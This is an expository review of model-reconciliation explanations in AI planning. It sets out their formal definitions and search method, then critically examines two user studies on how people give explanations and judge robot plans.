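# User studies of model-reconciliation explanations in automated planning

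## What a model-reconciliation explanation says

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It might plan how a warehouse robot carries a box from one shelf to another, or help a fire commander send out engines and crews. Users sometimes get a plan they did not expect and want to know the reason for it. A model-reconciliation explanation gives the reason by telling them where the system's description of the task differs from the one they seem to have in mind.

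Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed this form of explanation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They argued that most earlier work had the planner justify a plan by its own description of the task. This kind of explanation, which they called a soliloquy, may help a developer who already knows that description, but it does little for someone who pictures the task differently.

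### Models, plans and costs

A planner works from a model, a formal description of the task that lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can carry it out, effects that make some facts true and others false, and a cost. Chakraborti and colleagues use the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, as their running example. In its model, the "move" action requires the arm to be tucked in and the torso lowered, because the robot may topple over if it drives in any other posture.

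A plan is a sequence of actions. It works in a given model if the agent can carry out every action in order and the goal holds at the end. The plan's cost in that model is the sum of its actions' costs if it works and infinite if it fails. A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan has a lower cost in that model.

A plan's cost and optimality therefore depend on the model as well as the plan. When the Fetch robot has to take a block to another place, its lowest-cost plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Someone who does not know that the robot could topple if it moves with its arm untucked would see tucking the arm as a wasted action.

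In a simpler case, a robot has to cross a building by one of three routes, and every step has equal weight. The robot and the person supervising it have different maps.

| Place | Length | Person's map | Agent's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 steps | clear | blocked |
| Route B | 6 steps | clear | blocked |
| Route C | 8 steps | blocked | clear |
| Distant storeroom | on no route | clear | blocked |

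The robot takes route C, the only one it can use according to its map. On the person's map, route C is impossible and route A looks optimal. A robot doesn't need to explain an explicable plan, meaning one that already looks optimal to the person. Here that plan would be route A, but the robot's map rules it out, so the robot has to explain its choice of C.

### The problem and the search for an answer

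The agent's model is the one the planner used to compute the plan. The attributed model, which the papers call the human mental model, is the agent's estimate of the model the person believes the agent is using. A model difference is a single fact that differs between the two, such as whether route A is blocked. Given a plan that is optimal in the agent's model, the model reconciliation problem is to find a set of differences that makes the same plan optimal in the attributed model once the person has taken them in.

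Write R for the agent's model, H for the attributed model, π for the agent's plan and E for the set of differences that the agent states. C(π, M) is the cost of π in a model M, and C⋆(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the journal version of the theory, count E as an explanation if

C(π, R) = C⋆(R) and C(π, H + E) = C⋆(H + E),

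where H + E is the attributed model after the update.

The definition of 2017 was more lenient. Chakraborti and colleagues required only that E narrow the gap between the agent's plan and the best plan in the attributed model:

C(π, H + E) − C⋆(H + E) < C(π, H) − C⋆(H).

They reserved the word "complete" for an explanation that reduces the gap to zero. On the person's map, the gap starts out infinite because route C is impassable there. The statement "C is clear" reduces it to 8 − 4 = 4. Adding "A is blocked" makes route B the best alternative and reduces the gap to 8 − 6 = 2. Adding "B is blocked" brings it to zero. So "C is clear" alone is an explanation under the older definition but not the newer one.

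Both versions assume that the person can find the lowest-cost plan in a model as well as the planner can. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that one could relax this assumption by accepting plans whose cost is within a small margin of the best. The assumption is mild for three routes on a map but much stronger for a long plan whose actions depend on one another.

Chakraborti and colleagues find E by searching through models, whereas an ordinary planner searches through sequences of actions. They write each model as a list of elementary statements, for example that route C is clear at the start, or that "move" has a tucked arm as a condition. Two models differ by the statements that appear on only one of their lists. The search begins at the attributed model. Each step adds or removes one statement, and the program then solves the planning problem again to check whether the agent's plan has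 become optimal. The program uses A*, a standard search method, and examines smaller sets of changes before larger ones, so the first set that works is as small as possible.

In the example, the two maps differ in four ways, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models, including the two maps themselves. Route C is not optimal in any of the four models one change away from the person's map, or in any of the six models two changes away. It is optimal in exactly one of the four models three changes away, the one in which A and B are blocked and C is clear. Among sets of changes of equal size, the program first tries those that concern the agent's plan or the plan that currently looks optimal to the person. These plans are initially routes C and A, and B replaces A once A is blocked, so the storeroom never gets priority.

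Every step of the search requires solving a planning problem, so the search takes much longer as the models differ more. In BlocksWorld, a standard test task about stacking blocks, one search by Chakraborti and colleagues took 18 seconds when the models differed in three statements and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

### Plan-only, minimal and full explanations

The authors compare several ways of choosing what to state. A plan-only explanation (plan patch explanation, or PPE) gives the differences that concern actions in the plan. A minimal explanation (minimally complete explanation, or MCE) gives the smallest set of differences that makes the plan optimal in the updated attributed model. A full explanation (model patch explanation, or MPE) gives every difference between the two models.

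| Explanation | What the agent states | Best route on the updated map |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-only (PPE) | C is clear | A, 4 steps |
| Minimal (MCE) | C is clear; A is blocked; B is blocked | C, 8 steps |
| Full (MPE) | C is clear; A is blocked; B is blocked; the storeroom is blocked | C, 8 steps |

After the plan-only explanation, the person knows that the robot can get through by route C, but not why it doesn't use route A, which is half as long. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an experimental paper with the same main title as the original one, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) write that a plan-only explanation ensures that the agent can carry out the plan, but not that the plan is optimal.

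The formal definition of a plan-only explanation covers the costs, conditions and effects of the plan's actions, but two maps of one building differ in the starting situation. For maps, the table therefore uses the natural counterpart, which is the state of the corridors that the plan passes through. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book that collects the group's work, the version used in the search-and-rescue experiments also took account of one plan that would be optimal for the person. For the three routes, this would add "A is blocked" to the message, and route B would still look better than C.

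The plan-only explanation is the shortest here only because of the example chosen. In computer tests, Chakraborti and colleagues generated explanations for four problems in each of three standard planning tasks. In Rover, where the two models differed in ten statements, plan-only explanations had nine or ten items and minimal ones had one or two. Only the minimal explanations guaranteed that the plan was optimal. In BlocksWorld, also with ten differences, plan-only explanations had four to eight items and minimal ones had two or three. In Logistics, a task about transporting goods, the models differed in five statements, and the minimal explanations needed four or five of them, so they left out one at most. A minimal explanation can leave out more when fewer of the differences affect the choice of plan.

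A minimal explanation can stop being sufficient when the person later learns about a difference it left out. For the Fetch, the minimal explanation has one item, that the robot must tuck its arm before it moves, which is enough to make the tuck look necessary. If the person then learns that the torso must also be down, the plan seems to lack an action, because she does not know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A monotonic explanation remains sufficient whatever further differences the person learns about, and the shortest one is called the minimally monotonic explanation (MME). For the Fetch, the MME contains two of the three differences, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. For the three routes, the minimal explanation is already monotonic because the storeroom affects no route.

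The explanation's length also depends on the question. A foil is the alternative plan a person expected and compares with the agent's plan. If the supervisor asks "why not route A?", the agent can answer with two statements, that A is blocked and that C is clear. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the open question "why this plan?" as a question about all possible foils, so the minimal explanation must also address route B, even though nobody has mentioned it.

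### Four things that are easy to confuse

All these definitions compare the agent's model with the attributed model, and the calculation doesn't check either model against the actual building. Route A is blocked in the agent's model but may be passable in the building. The person has her own beliefs about the building, which she would rely on if she had to walk through it herself. She also has an idea of what the agent believes, meaning what its model contains, and the attributed model represents that idea.

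In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati define separate symbols for the robot's model, the human's own model, the model the human thinks the robot has, and the robot's approximation of that third model. They then use one symbol for the last two, because the robot has only the approximation to work with. This simplification is reasonable for an algorithm, but it means that the robot bases its explanation on a guess about the person. A bad guess can produce an explanation that omits something she needed or repeats something she already knew.

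Sreedharan and colleagues offer a partial remedy. When the agent is unsure which of several models the person holds, it looks for one set of statements that makes the plan optimal in all of them. If the robot cannot tell whether the supervisor already knows that C is clear, it tells her anyway. It can also ask her, which may allow a shorter message. Both methods deal with uncertainty about what the person believes about the agent, but neither changes the agent's own beliefs about the building.

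The agent also cannot infer the attributed model directly from the person's behavior. Sreedharan and colleagues observe in a footnote that records of how people act reveal the models they use for their own planning, not their models of the robot. The two coincide for what the researchers call "self-centered humans", who assume that the robot sees the task as they do.

A person can accept an explanation as an account of what the robot believes without believing it herself. Suppose the supervisor walked down route A ten minutes ago and found it clear. The robot tells her that A and B are blocked and C is clear. She can accept that the robot believes this, and see why it is heading for C, but she has good grounds to doubt that A is blocked. The explanation has worked by the formal definition, since C is now optimal in the model she attributes to the robot. She still has good reason to stop the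 robot and tell it about route A. A colleague who has never been in the building may hear the same explanation and conclude that A is blocked. The explanation changes the model they both attribute to the robot, but it changes only his beliefs about the building.

Sreedharan and colleagues' program prints explanations such as "remove-INIT-has-clear_path P1 P9", which means that the starting situation does not include a clear path from P1 to P9. The line does not indicate whose starting situation it describes. When it is put into ordinary English as "the path from P1 to P9 is blocked", it reads as a report on the building.

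The papers use both readings. Sreedharan and colleagues define the attributed model as the one that the person takes the robot to be using. In their search-and-rescue example, however, a commander outside a damaged building "incorrectly believes" that a path is clear, which is a belief about the building. The two readings are easy to conflate here because the robot and commander start from the same blueprint, and only the robot learns how the disaster has changed the building. The commander's outdated map then represents both what she believes about the building and what she expects the robot to believe. If the robot's map is right, the difference matters little, because she should correct both beliefs in the same way.

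### The agent's model as the reference

Every difference that the agent states comes from its own model, because the program may add a statement to the attributed model only if the agent's model contains it, and may remove one only if the agent's model lacks it. As Chakraborti and colleagues write, "all these changes are consistent with the model of the planner". An agent whose map shows A blocked can therefore never produce an explanation that includes "A is clear", even if many people have just come through A.

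Their reason is that a planner able to state things absent from its own model could give explanations it knows to be untrue and so deceive the person. Sreedharan and colleagues repeat the point almost word for word in a footnote. This is a good reason for the rule, but the rule only keeps the agent from saying what its model contradicts. A robot with a faulty sensor can follow it and still tell the supervisor something false about the building.

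The computer tests had the same direction built in, so the agent was right about every difference. Chakraborti and colleagues made each attributed model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the agent's model. They call the deletions "faults in the human model" and label the full list of differences "ground truth" in their results table. This procedure is sensible for measuring search speed and explanation length, since neither depends on who is right.

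As early as 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues recognized that an agent could be wrong. They noted that the person might use an explanation to update her own model or might negotiate, for instance to have the robot's model updated. Their list of future work included cases in which nobody knows the ground truth, where the explanation process might have to consider a range of possible models and refine them in dialogue with the person.

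In the journal version, Sreedharan and colleagues state more explicitly that "the robot model need not be the ground truth" and that the robot can explain only with respect to what it believes to be true. They add that the robot may turn out to be wrong about the world and may then have to revise its model in further dialogue. Chakraborti and colleagues make nearly the same remark in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*. The remark does not alter the definition in either paper. The set E contains only changes to the attributed model, so a person's correction to the agent's model has to happen outside the problem that the algorithm solves.

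The book keeps that definition in its chapter on explanation and discusses the agent's possible errors elsewhere. In a discussion of whether robots should ever lie for the good of a team, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the robot's information may be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a change in circumstances. They go further in the chapter on applications, which describes RADAR, a program that helps people such as fire commanders make plans. RADAR gives minimal explanations, and the user can approve each stated difference or reject it if she thinks the planner's model is wrong. In their example, RADAR lists two differences: the commander must alert the fire chief before sending rescuers, and also before sending big engines. The commander accepts the first and rejects the second, and RADAR changes its own model and makes a new plan.

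## Which differences people mention when they explain a plan themselves

When Chakraborti and colleagues began their experiments, researchers had defined minimal, full and plan-only explanations and measured them on computers, but the team knew of no earlier tests with people. In Study 1 of their experimental paper, participants took the robot's place and had to justify its plan to a teammate. The researchers then compared the differences participants mentioned with those the algorithm would have chosen.

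### The task

Each participant saw two maps of a damaged building side by side. The left one was the actual map, with the robot's starting point, goal and plan. The right one was the teammate's map, which could show rubble in the wrong places. The robot could remove only some of the rubble. Participants had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by annotating the teammate's map with the changes they thought relevant. The researchers first showed them how to annotate a sample map, without showing them an explanation, and then gave them 12 plans to explain.

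Twelve people worked under these instructions alone (the free condition). The researchers also told ten others (the brief condition) to use the least information they felt would be enough. The participants were students aged 18 to 29 who had answered an email from the department secretary, and each received $10. The researchers discarded the data of five more people who had misinterpreted the instructions. That is a sizeable share of the 27, which suggests that the task was not easy to grasp.

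| Hypothesis | Prediction | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | People use model differences as a key ingredient of their explanations | Supported |
| H1a | They prefer complete explanations (minimal or full) to plan-only ones when the teammate could have several alternatives in mind | Supported |
| H2 | They leave out details that are irrelevant to the plan | Not supported |
| H2a | Their explanations are closer to minimal than to full ones | Not supported |
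| H2b | They lean further towards minimal explanations when communication is restricted | Supported |

### What people marked on the map

The researchers classified each explanation as minimal, full, plan-only or other. Sreedharan and colleagues add in the journal version that, to do this, they checked each one against what the algorithm might have generated.

People mostly gave full explanations in the free condition and minimal ones in the brief condition. Few people in either condition gave plan-only explanations, and few explanations fell outside all the types. In the three-route example, a typical person in the free condition would have marked all four differences, including the blocked storeroom, which doesn't affect the plan. A typical person in the brief condition would have left out only the storeroom.

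Chakraborti and colleagues had expected people to drop irrelevant details without being told to, and they call the result of the free condition surprising. They suggest it happened because the full lists were short enough to write out and nobody was under time pressure. Effort may also have played a part, since listing every difference only requires comparing two pictures, while finding the smallest sufficient set requires working out which routes the teammate would otherwise prefer and what would rule each of them out. Someone who marks everything avoids that work and can still be sure of meeting the instructions. People might choose differently if the maps differed in fifty places.

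The brief condition's instructions came close to defining a minimal explanation, because they asked the students to make the plan correct and optimal on the teammate's map with as little information as possible. The minimal explanations they produced show that they could find them by eye, while the algorithm needs to search through many models. The result is weaker evidence about what they would choose to tell someone.

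The same caution applies to the shortage of plan-only explanations. Both conditions asked people to show that the plan was optimal, and a plan-only explanation may fail to do that, so people who avoided it may have been following instructions. Chakraborti and colleagues used the same 12 maps in their second study, where they note that the plan-only explanation could not establish optimality on four of them (five, by another count in the same paper). On the other seven or eight maps, it was as complete as the other explanations, so people's choices there cannot be evidence of a preference for completeness. Chakraborti and colleagues also do not explain how they classified an annotation that matched more than one type.

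The samples are small too. If everyone finished, the free condition produced 144 explanations and the brief condition 120, but they came from only 22 people. One person who decided on the first map to copy every difference would have added twelve full explanations to the count. The paper includes no significance test. The shift between the conditions looks large as described and is probably real, but the study gives little basis for estimating how common each habit is.

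After the last map, participants rated on a five-point scale whether map updates had been necessary to explain their plans, whether they had been sufficient, and whether the plans had been easy to explain. In the free condition, most people agreed that the updates were necessary but were less confident that they were sufficient. Participants in the brief condition showed the same pattern but were less confident, which the authors attribute to the demand for brevity. The summary table reports stronger agreement than these answers show, stating that participants largely agreed that model reconciliation was both necessary and sufficient.

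### Explanations that fitted no type

Many people in the free condition added written comments to their worksheets, which fits their doubts about sufficiency. These comments also make the small "other" category hard to interpret. If someone marked every difference and then wrote a sentence about costs, the researchers could have counted that as a full explanation, so the size of the category doesn't show how often people wanted to say more than they could mark on the map. Chakraborti and colleagues describe three things people did that the definitions don't cover.

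Some participants left out what the teammate would find out anyway. If the robot has already driven down a corridor that the teammate thought was blocked, the teammate can conclude that there was no rubble in it. In the three-route example, a supervisor who has watched the robot get through route C only needs to hear that A and B are blocked. The paper describes this as a way to make explanations of finished plans shorter than the minimal explanation. The supervisor then has to take on trust only the statements about A and B, which the robot never entered.

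Other participants argued against a specific foil. Nobody had asked them a question, so they had to guess from the teammate's map which plan the teammate would expect. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues give a formal version for foils that the user names. The explanation E then only has to satisfy

C(π, H + E) ≤ C(π′, H + E) for every named foil π′,

so the agent's plan must cost no more than each of the named alternatives, while other plans may still look cheaper. The user may then come back with another foil, so the explanation can take several rounds. A participant in Study 1 who guessed the wrong foil would never have found out, because no teammate replied.

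Some people compared costs for the listener instead of leaving the listener to work them out. For instance, they might say that the robot could clear the rubble from a short route, but the detour would still cost less. This comparison is not in the set E if both maps already agree on the lengths and the rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in the book that even a person who knows the agent's exact model may misjudge whether a plan is optimal. One remedy they describe is for the agent to show a specific alternative and point out that it costs more.

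An explanation can consist entirely of comparing the quality of two plans, even when nobody's model is wrong. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues consider how to explain why a planning problem allows a better plan than the same problem with an added constraint. The method they examine removes details from both problems until the difference in quality is as small as possible.

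### Whether people explain this way unprompted

Chakraborti and colleagues wanted to know whether a person would "naturally" explain by model reconciliation, but they acknowledge that they "primed the subjects to annotate changes in the map". They justify this by saying that the theory they were testing starts from the communication of model differences, so they made the same assumption and asked which kinds of explanation were useful. They add that participants could go beyond annotations, and could report afterwards whether the annotations had been necessary or sufficient.

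This is a fair defence of comparing minimal, full and plan-only explanations, which all consist of model differences. It does not support H1, the prediction that people would make such differences a key part of their explanations. The researchers gave participants the teammate's map and told them to convince the teammate by updating it, so participants could hardly have done anything else. The free text did give them another way to explain, and they used it. The question about necessity was a weaker check because it came after 12 rounds in which participants had been told to annotate. To test H1, the researchers would have needed a group with the same maps and plans, a blank sheet and no mention of annotations.

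In the later book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the study without mentioning the priming and conclude that in many cases people "do naturally calculate explanations" of these types. The brief condition is decent evidence that people can calculate them, but the study has no condition that could show they do so naturally.

When people can explain a plan only in words, what they mention depends heavily on the task. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to write messages that would help a partner find a treasure in a maze. The writers saw the whole map, but the partner would see only the area around them. In a keyword count over the 1,200 messages, about 75% included information about the goal's location, about 75% included step-by-step directions, and 97% included broader guidance, such as what to do on reaching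 a certain landmark. The messages averaged 21 words and were longer for maps with many corridors and dead ends (a rank correlation of 0.73), but not for maps where the treasure was farther away (0.08). The writers thus seem to have given more detail where a partner could easily go wrong, although they weren't told to be selective. The free explainers in Study 1 were less selective, perhaps because marking a map takes less effort than writing a sentence.

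The side-by-side display also showed participants exactly what the teammate believed, which people normally have to find out by talking. They do this in the MapTask corpus, a collection of 128 recorded conversations first described in 1991, in which one person guides another along a route. Neither can see the other's map, and about half of the landmarks differ between the maps. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to label some 13,000 mentions of landmarks with what the speaker and the listener each took them to refer to. In a check of 504 mentions against human labels, GPT-5 made at least one error on 5.6% of them.

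The two people meant different landmarks in only 1.8% of all mentions. The rate rose to 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on the guide's map and once on the partner's, because both people could wrongly think they meant the same one. Participants in Study 1 could not overlook a difference in this way because they could see both maps.

Pairs also tended to drop a landmark that only one of them had and carry on with the route. They referred to such a landmark about four times per conversation on average, compared with eight for a landmark that was the same on both maps. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people quickly rule such landmarks out as reference points.

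Participants in the maze and MapTask studies gave directions, while those in Study 1 explained why a plan was the best one. Justifying a plan may well require mentioning model differences more often than giving directions does. The maze and MapTask results therefore don't contradict H1, but they make it risky to assume that people who know about a difference will mention it.

In Study 1, the participants' map was also the correct one. Chakraborti and colleagues call the teammate's map "faulty", so every accurate annotation corrected the teammate. Participants had no reason to write "my sensor shows rubble here" or to ask whether the teammate had been down that corridor lately. Robots have no such guarantee about their own maps, and neither do most people who explain things to each other. In one MapTask conversation, the guide mistook the finish of the route for the start, and the pair had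 conflicting ideas of where they were for nearly half of the conversation. The guide kept giving directions and distances, such as "two inches to your left", instead of naming landmarks that the partner could have checked against their own map.

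## How people judge a plan after being told the differences

In their second study, Chakraborti and colleagues swapped the roles. Participants played the commander outside the building, looked at the robot's plans and could ask for explanations. The researchers wanted to know whether people who learn the differences between the maps can use them to judge how good a plan is.

### The game

Twenty-seven people aged 19 to 31 played a game on the 12 maps from Study 1. The researchers had told them that the robot's map might differ from theirs. On each map, they saw the robot's starting point and goal and asked for its plan, which appeared as a highlighted route. They then had to say whether the plan was optimal or merely workable ("satisficing", in the paper's term), or pass. Anyone who was unsure could first buy an explanation, which was a set of changes to their map.

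In the three-route example, the supervisor would see the robot's plan take route C, which looked blocked to her, even though the shorter route A looked clear. She could judge the plan as it stood, pass, or pay to learn that A and B are blocked and C is clear.

On six of the maps, every participant saw the plan that was optimal on the robot's map. Those who asked for an explanation got a randomly chosen type: minimal, full or plan-only. On the other six maps, some participants saw the robot's optimal plan with the same three types of explanation, while others saw an explicable plan or a "balanced" plan. Three of these maps had both an explicable and a balanced plan, and three had only one of them. Anyone who asked about an explicable plan got an empty explanation, because the plan already looked optimal on their map.

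A balanced plan is a compromise in which the robot accepts a somewhat costlier plan because it takes less explaining. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, an earlier report on the same experiment, have the robot choose the plan π and explanation E that minimize

|E| + α · (C(π, R) − C⋆(R)),

where |E| is the number of statements in the explanation and α is the weight the designer gives to extra cost. The plan must also look optimal to the person after the explanation. In their example, the robot can go through a gap left by a collapsed wall, which takes three statements to explain. It can also clear rubble from a corridor on another route, which costs more but takes only one statement.

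| Plan | Average cost on the robot's map | Average number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan, with a minimal explanation | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable plan | 16 | none |

With these averages, the robot would choose its optimal plan if α were above 0.5, the explicable plan if α were below about 0.13, and a compromise for values in between. These thresholds are only rough because the averages come from different mixes of maps. Still, a robot may give up a lot to avoid explaining itself, since the average cost of the explicable plans was almost three times that of the optimal ones.

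### What counted as a correct decision

The robot's optimal plan on its own map stayed the same whatever explanation a participant received. But the correct answer depended on the explanation, because Chakraborti and colleagues defined it by what the participant could work out from the updated map.

| Explanation of the robot's optimal plan | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Minimal or full | Optimal |
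| Plan-only, on a map where it rules out every better route | Optimal |
| Plan-only, on a map where a better route still seems open | Workable |

In the three-route example, a supervisor who hears only "C is clear" should call the plan workable, and one who gets the minimal explanation should call it optimal. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti and colleagues write that participants had to make this distinction by identifying whether a plan "looks optimal or satisficing to them".

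This definition suits a test of the theory, which predicts how a plan will look in the updated attributed model. But it counts some good reasoning as an error. For example, a supervisor who assumes the robot plans competently might hear "C is clear", conclude that something must be wrong with A and B, and call the plan optimal. Her answer would count as an error even though she is right about the robot's map.

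By the same logic, someone who sees an explicable plan, or a balanced plan with its short explanation, should judge it optimal even when the robot's map contains a much better one. The plan is then consistent with what the person believes, but they overestimate how good it is. The published paper covers balanced plans only briefly, to keep the focus on explanations.

### What an explanation was worth

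A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. An explanation cost 5 points, and passing cost nothing. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being correct can therefore expect

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

points from giving it. Even a coin toss between the two answers brings in 15 points on average, so a player who cared only about points had no reason to pass, except for fear of the 400-point penalty that the researchers had announced for accepting an impossible plan, though the game contained none.

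An explanation that raises a player's chance of a correct answer from p to q adds 70(q − p) points on average, and requesting it deducts 5 points. It is worth requesting when q − p is greater than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. An undecided player (50% sure) who would be 90% sure after an explanation can expect to gain 28 points before the deduction. A player who is already 95% sure can gain at most 3.5 points, which is less than the deduction.

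Everyone received $10 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $10 that increased in steps with the final score. These rules lead to the following results for players who never passed.

| Correct answers out of 12 | No explanations | An explanation on every map |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600 points, $10 bonus | 540 points, $10 bonus |
| 11 | 530 points, $7 bonus | 470 points, $7 bonus |
| 10 | 460 points, $7 bonus | 400 points, $5 bonus |
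| 9 | 390 points, $5 bonus | 330 points, $3 bonus |
| 8 | 320 points, $3 bonus | 260 points, $3 bonus |
| 7 | 250 points, $3 bonus | 190 points, no bonus |
| 6 | 180 points, no bonus | 120 points, no bonus |

The top bonus started at 540 points, the score of someone who bought an explanation on every map and was always right. A player aiming for it could buy every explanation without losing any money, but a single wrong answer put it out of reach. Chakraborti and colleagues wanted the fee to discourage people from asking unless they were unsure. The fee lowered a player's score but often made no difference to the payment. The researchers don't report the scores, so it is unclear how many players did well enough for this to matter.

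### Judgments after an explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who bought an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". They had predicted that people would recognize an optimal plan after a minimal or full explanation, and that after a plan-only explanation people would see that the robot could carry out the plan but that a better plan might exist. They consider both predictions supported. The paper presents the results in a chart, without a significance test.

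A high overall success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because "optimal" was usually the correct answer. It was correct after every minimal or full explanation of the robot's optimal plan, and after plan-only explanations on seven or eight of the 12 maps. If the three types of explanation were equally common on every map, someone who always answered "optimal" without reading the explanations would have been right 86% or 89% of the time.

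The informative cases are the plan-only explanations that left a better route open, because this habit would have produced a wrong answer every time. Chakraborti and colleagues write that participants chose correctly there too, which is the study's best evidence that people used the content of the explanations. There can't have been many such cases. With 27 players, three equally common types of explanation, and explanations requested about 60% of the time, each map would have produced about five judgments of a plan-only explanation. The total for the maps in question would be 22 to 27, or fewer if some players saw a different kind of plan on them.

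It is also unclear whether there were four or five such maps. The results section lists five (maps 1, 2, 3, 8 and 11), and Sreedharan and colleagues repeat both counts in their journal version. The discrepancy matters more here than in Study 1 because it affects the scoring. If the plan-only explanation did establish optimality on one of the five, the correct answer for that map was "optimal" rather than "workable". With about five judgments per map, scoring one map incorrectly could noticeably change the result.

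The random choice of explanation is a strength of the design. Players decided to ask for an explanation before they knew which type they would get, so those who received a minimal one should have been much like those who received a full or plan-only one. The types can therefore be compared fairly, at least on the six maps where everyone saw the robot's optimal plan. The paper uses this comparison to argue that people can tell complete explanations from incomplete ones. It doesn't discuss whether people judged plans better after a minimal explanation than after a full one, although the main argument for minimal explanations is that they spare people irrelevant detail.

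Every group could ask for explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations improved people's judgments. The players who chose not to ask are a poor substitute for a control group, since they may have found the map easier or cared less about the result. The published analysis leaves them out. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this by saying that these players may have been using a different model from the one on the screen, in which case their answers couldn't be used to evaluate explanations designed for the on-screen model.

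This is a reasonable way to test the theory under its own assumptions, but it makes the result less useful for predicting how well explanations from real robots will work. A robot outside the laboratory has to guess what the commander believes, and its explanations are most likely to fail for people whose beliefs differ from that guess. Asking for an explanation also doesn't prove that someone has adopted the map they were shown. Removing the explanation button on a random half of the maps would have been an easy way to add a control group.

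### When people asked for an explanation

According to the theory, a person should ask for an explanation when the plan looks suboptimal on their map and has no reason to ask otherwise. Participants followed this pattern only loosely. They asked about 60% of the time when the plan looked suboptimal and about a third of the time when it was explicable, meaning optimal on their map.

The difference is in the predicted direction and suggests that people ask for fewer explanations when plans are explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues also found that people asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about the robot's optimal plans. They had expected this, since both kinds of plan look suboptimal on the person's map until the person gets the explanation. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't make people less likely to ask for one.

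The researchers give two reasons for the requests about explicable plans. The game rewarded caution, and people are imperfect planners, so participants may not have been sure that a plan was optimal even when it was. The researchers conclude that a robot choosing between plans should consider how hard each one is for a person to check, as well as its cost and the length of its explanation.

The warning that the robot's map might differ from theirs probably contributed too, because participants knew that a route that looked best to them might not be the best one. Under the scoring rules, an explanation was worth giving up points for if it could remove a little more than 7 percentage points of doubt. Their suspicion would often have been justified, judging by the high average cost of explicable plans on the robot's map. Yet the explanation they received was empty, because the robot only states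 differences that are needed to make its plan look optimal. Participants could easily have taken this to mean that the two maps agreed.

Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the missing requests to the limits of human inference and of the theory itself, which assumes that people can find the best plan on their own map. Someone who overlooks a shorter route will think the robot's plan is optimal and see no reason to ask about it.

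Other participants may have noticed the shorter route and still seen no need to pay. If the robot's plan ran through rubble on their map, they could guess that the rubble wasn't really there. Some explainers in Study 1 relied on a similar inference when they left out what the teammate would find out anyway. After a few maps, a participant might also have decided that the robot usually had a good reason for its detours and called its plans optimal. Someone who trusted their own map more could have called the same plan workable but not optimal, also without paying.

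The answers of those who didn't ask would help to separate these possibilities. "Workable" would suggest that they trusted their own map, and "optimal" that they either missed the shorter route or trusted the robot. Asking them to draw the best route they could see would show whether they had missed the shorter one. The papers do not report these answers, so the 40% could reflect a failure to understand the plan, trust in the robot or trust in the map. A designer would respond to each differently. People who missed the shorter route might need it pointed out, whereas those who trust the robot may not need an explanation at all.

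The average also doesn't show how much participants differed. In the 2017 report, Chakraborti and colleagues describe a distribution with two peaks, which suggests that some participants asked about most of the puzzling plans and others about few. They argue that the robot should therefore learn each person's preference instead of using one value of α for everybody. Two peaks can appear by chance among 27 people, but if the split is real, the judgments after explanations come mostly from the frequent askers, and the high success rate describes these more cautious players better than the whole group.

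The counts behind these percentages don't add up. The 2017 report lists 382 cases in which the robot's optimal plan required explanations, 25 with balanced plans and 40 with explicable plans, for a total of 447. But 27 participants with 12 maps each can produce only 324 cases. The March 2019 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues, in the proceedings of a conference on human-robot interaction, omits these counts but still gives 27 participants and 12 maps. The researchers don't explain the extra cases, which might come from repeated plays or from people they later excluded.

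If the figure of 40 is right, "about a third" means about 13 requests. Treating all 40 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 48%, but the true interval is probably wider because some cases came from the same people. The gap between a third and 60% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For balanced plans, 25 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference from the robot's optimal plans.

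No one appears to have repeated the game with new participants. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the same 27 people in their journal version. They also refer to user studies of related methods in other settings, including cargo transport, a warehouse and travel. Those studies can show whether similar explanations work elsewhere, but they can't confirm the results from these 12 maps.

### Ratings of the explanations and of the robot

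After the last map, participants rated five statements on a five-point scale. Three were about whether the explanations were helpful, easy to understand and satisfactory. The other two were "I trust the robot to work on its own" and "My trust in the robot increased during the study". Chakraborti and colleagues report that most participants agreed the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and that a majority strongly agreed their trust had increased.

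The ratings suggest that participants found the explanations acceptable, which matters because the method had previously been tested only on computers. The ratings are weaker evidence that one type of explanation is better than another, because each person could receive several types over the 12 maps and rated them all together. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti and colleagues describe participants as "overwhelmingly in favor of model reconciliation", but participants had no other form of explanation to compare it with, so their ratings are weak evidence of a preference for it.

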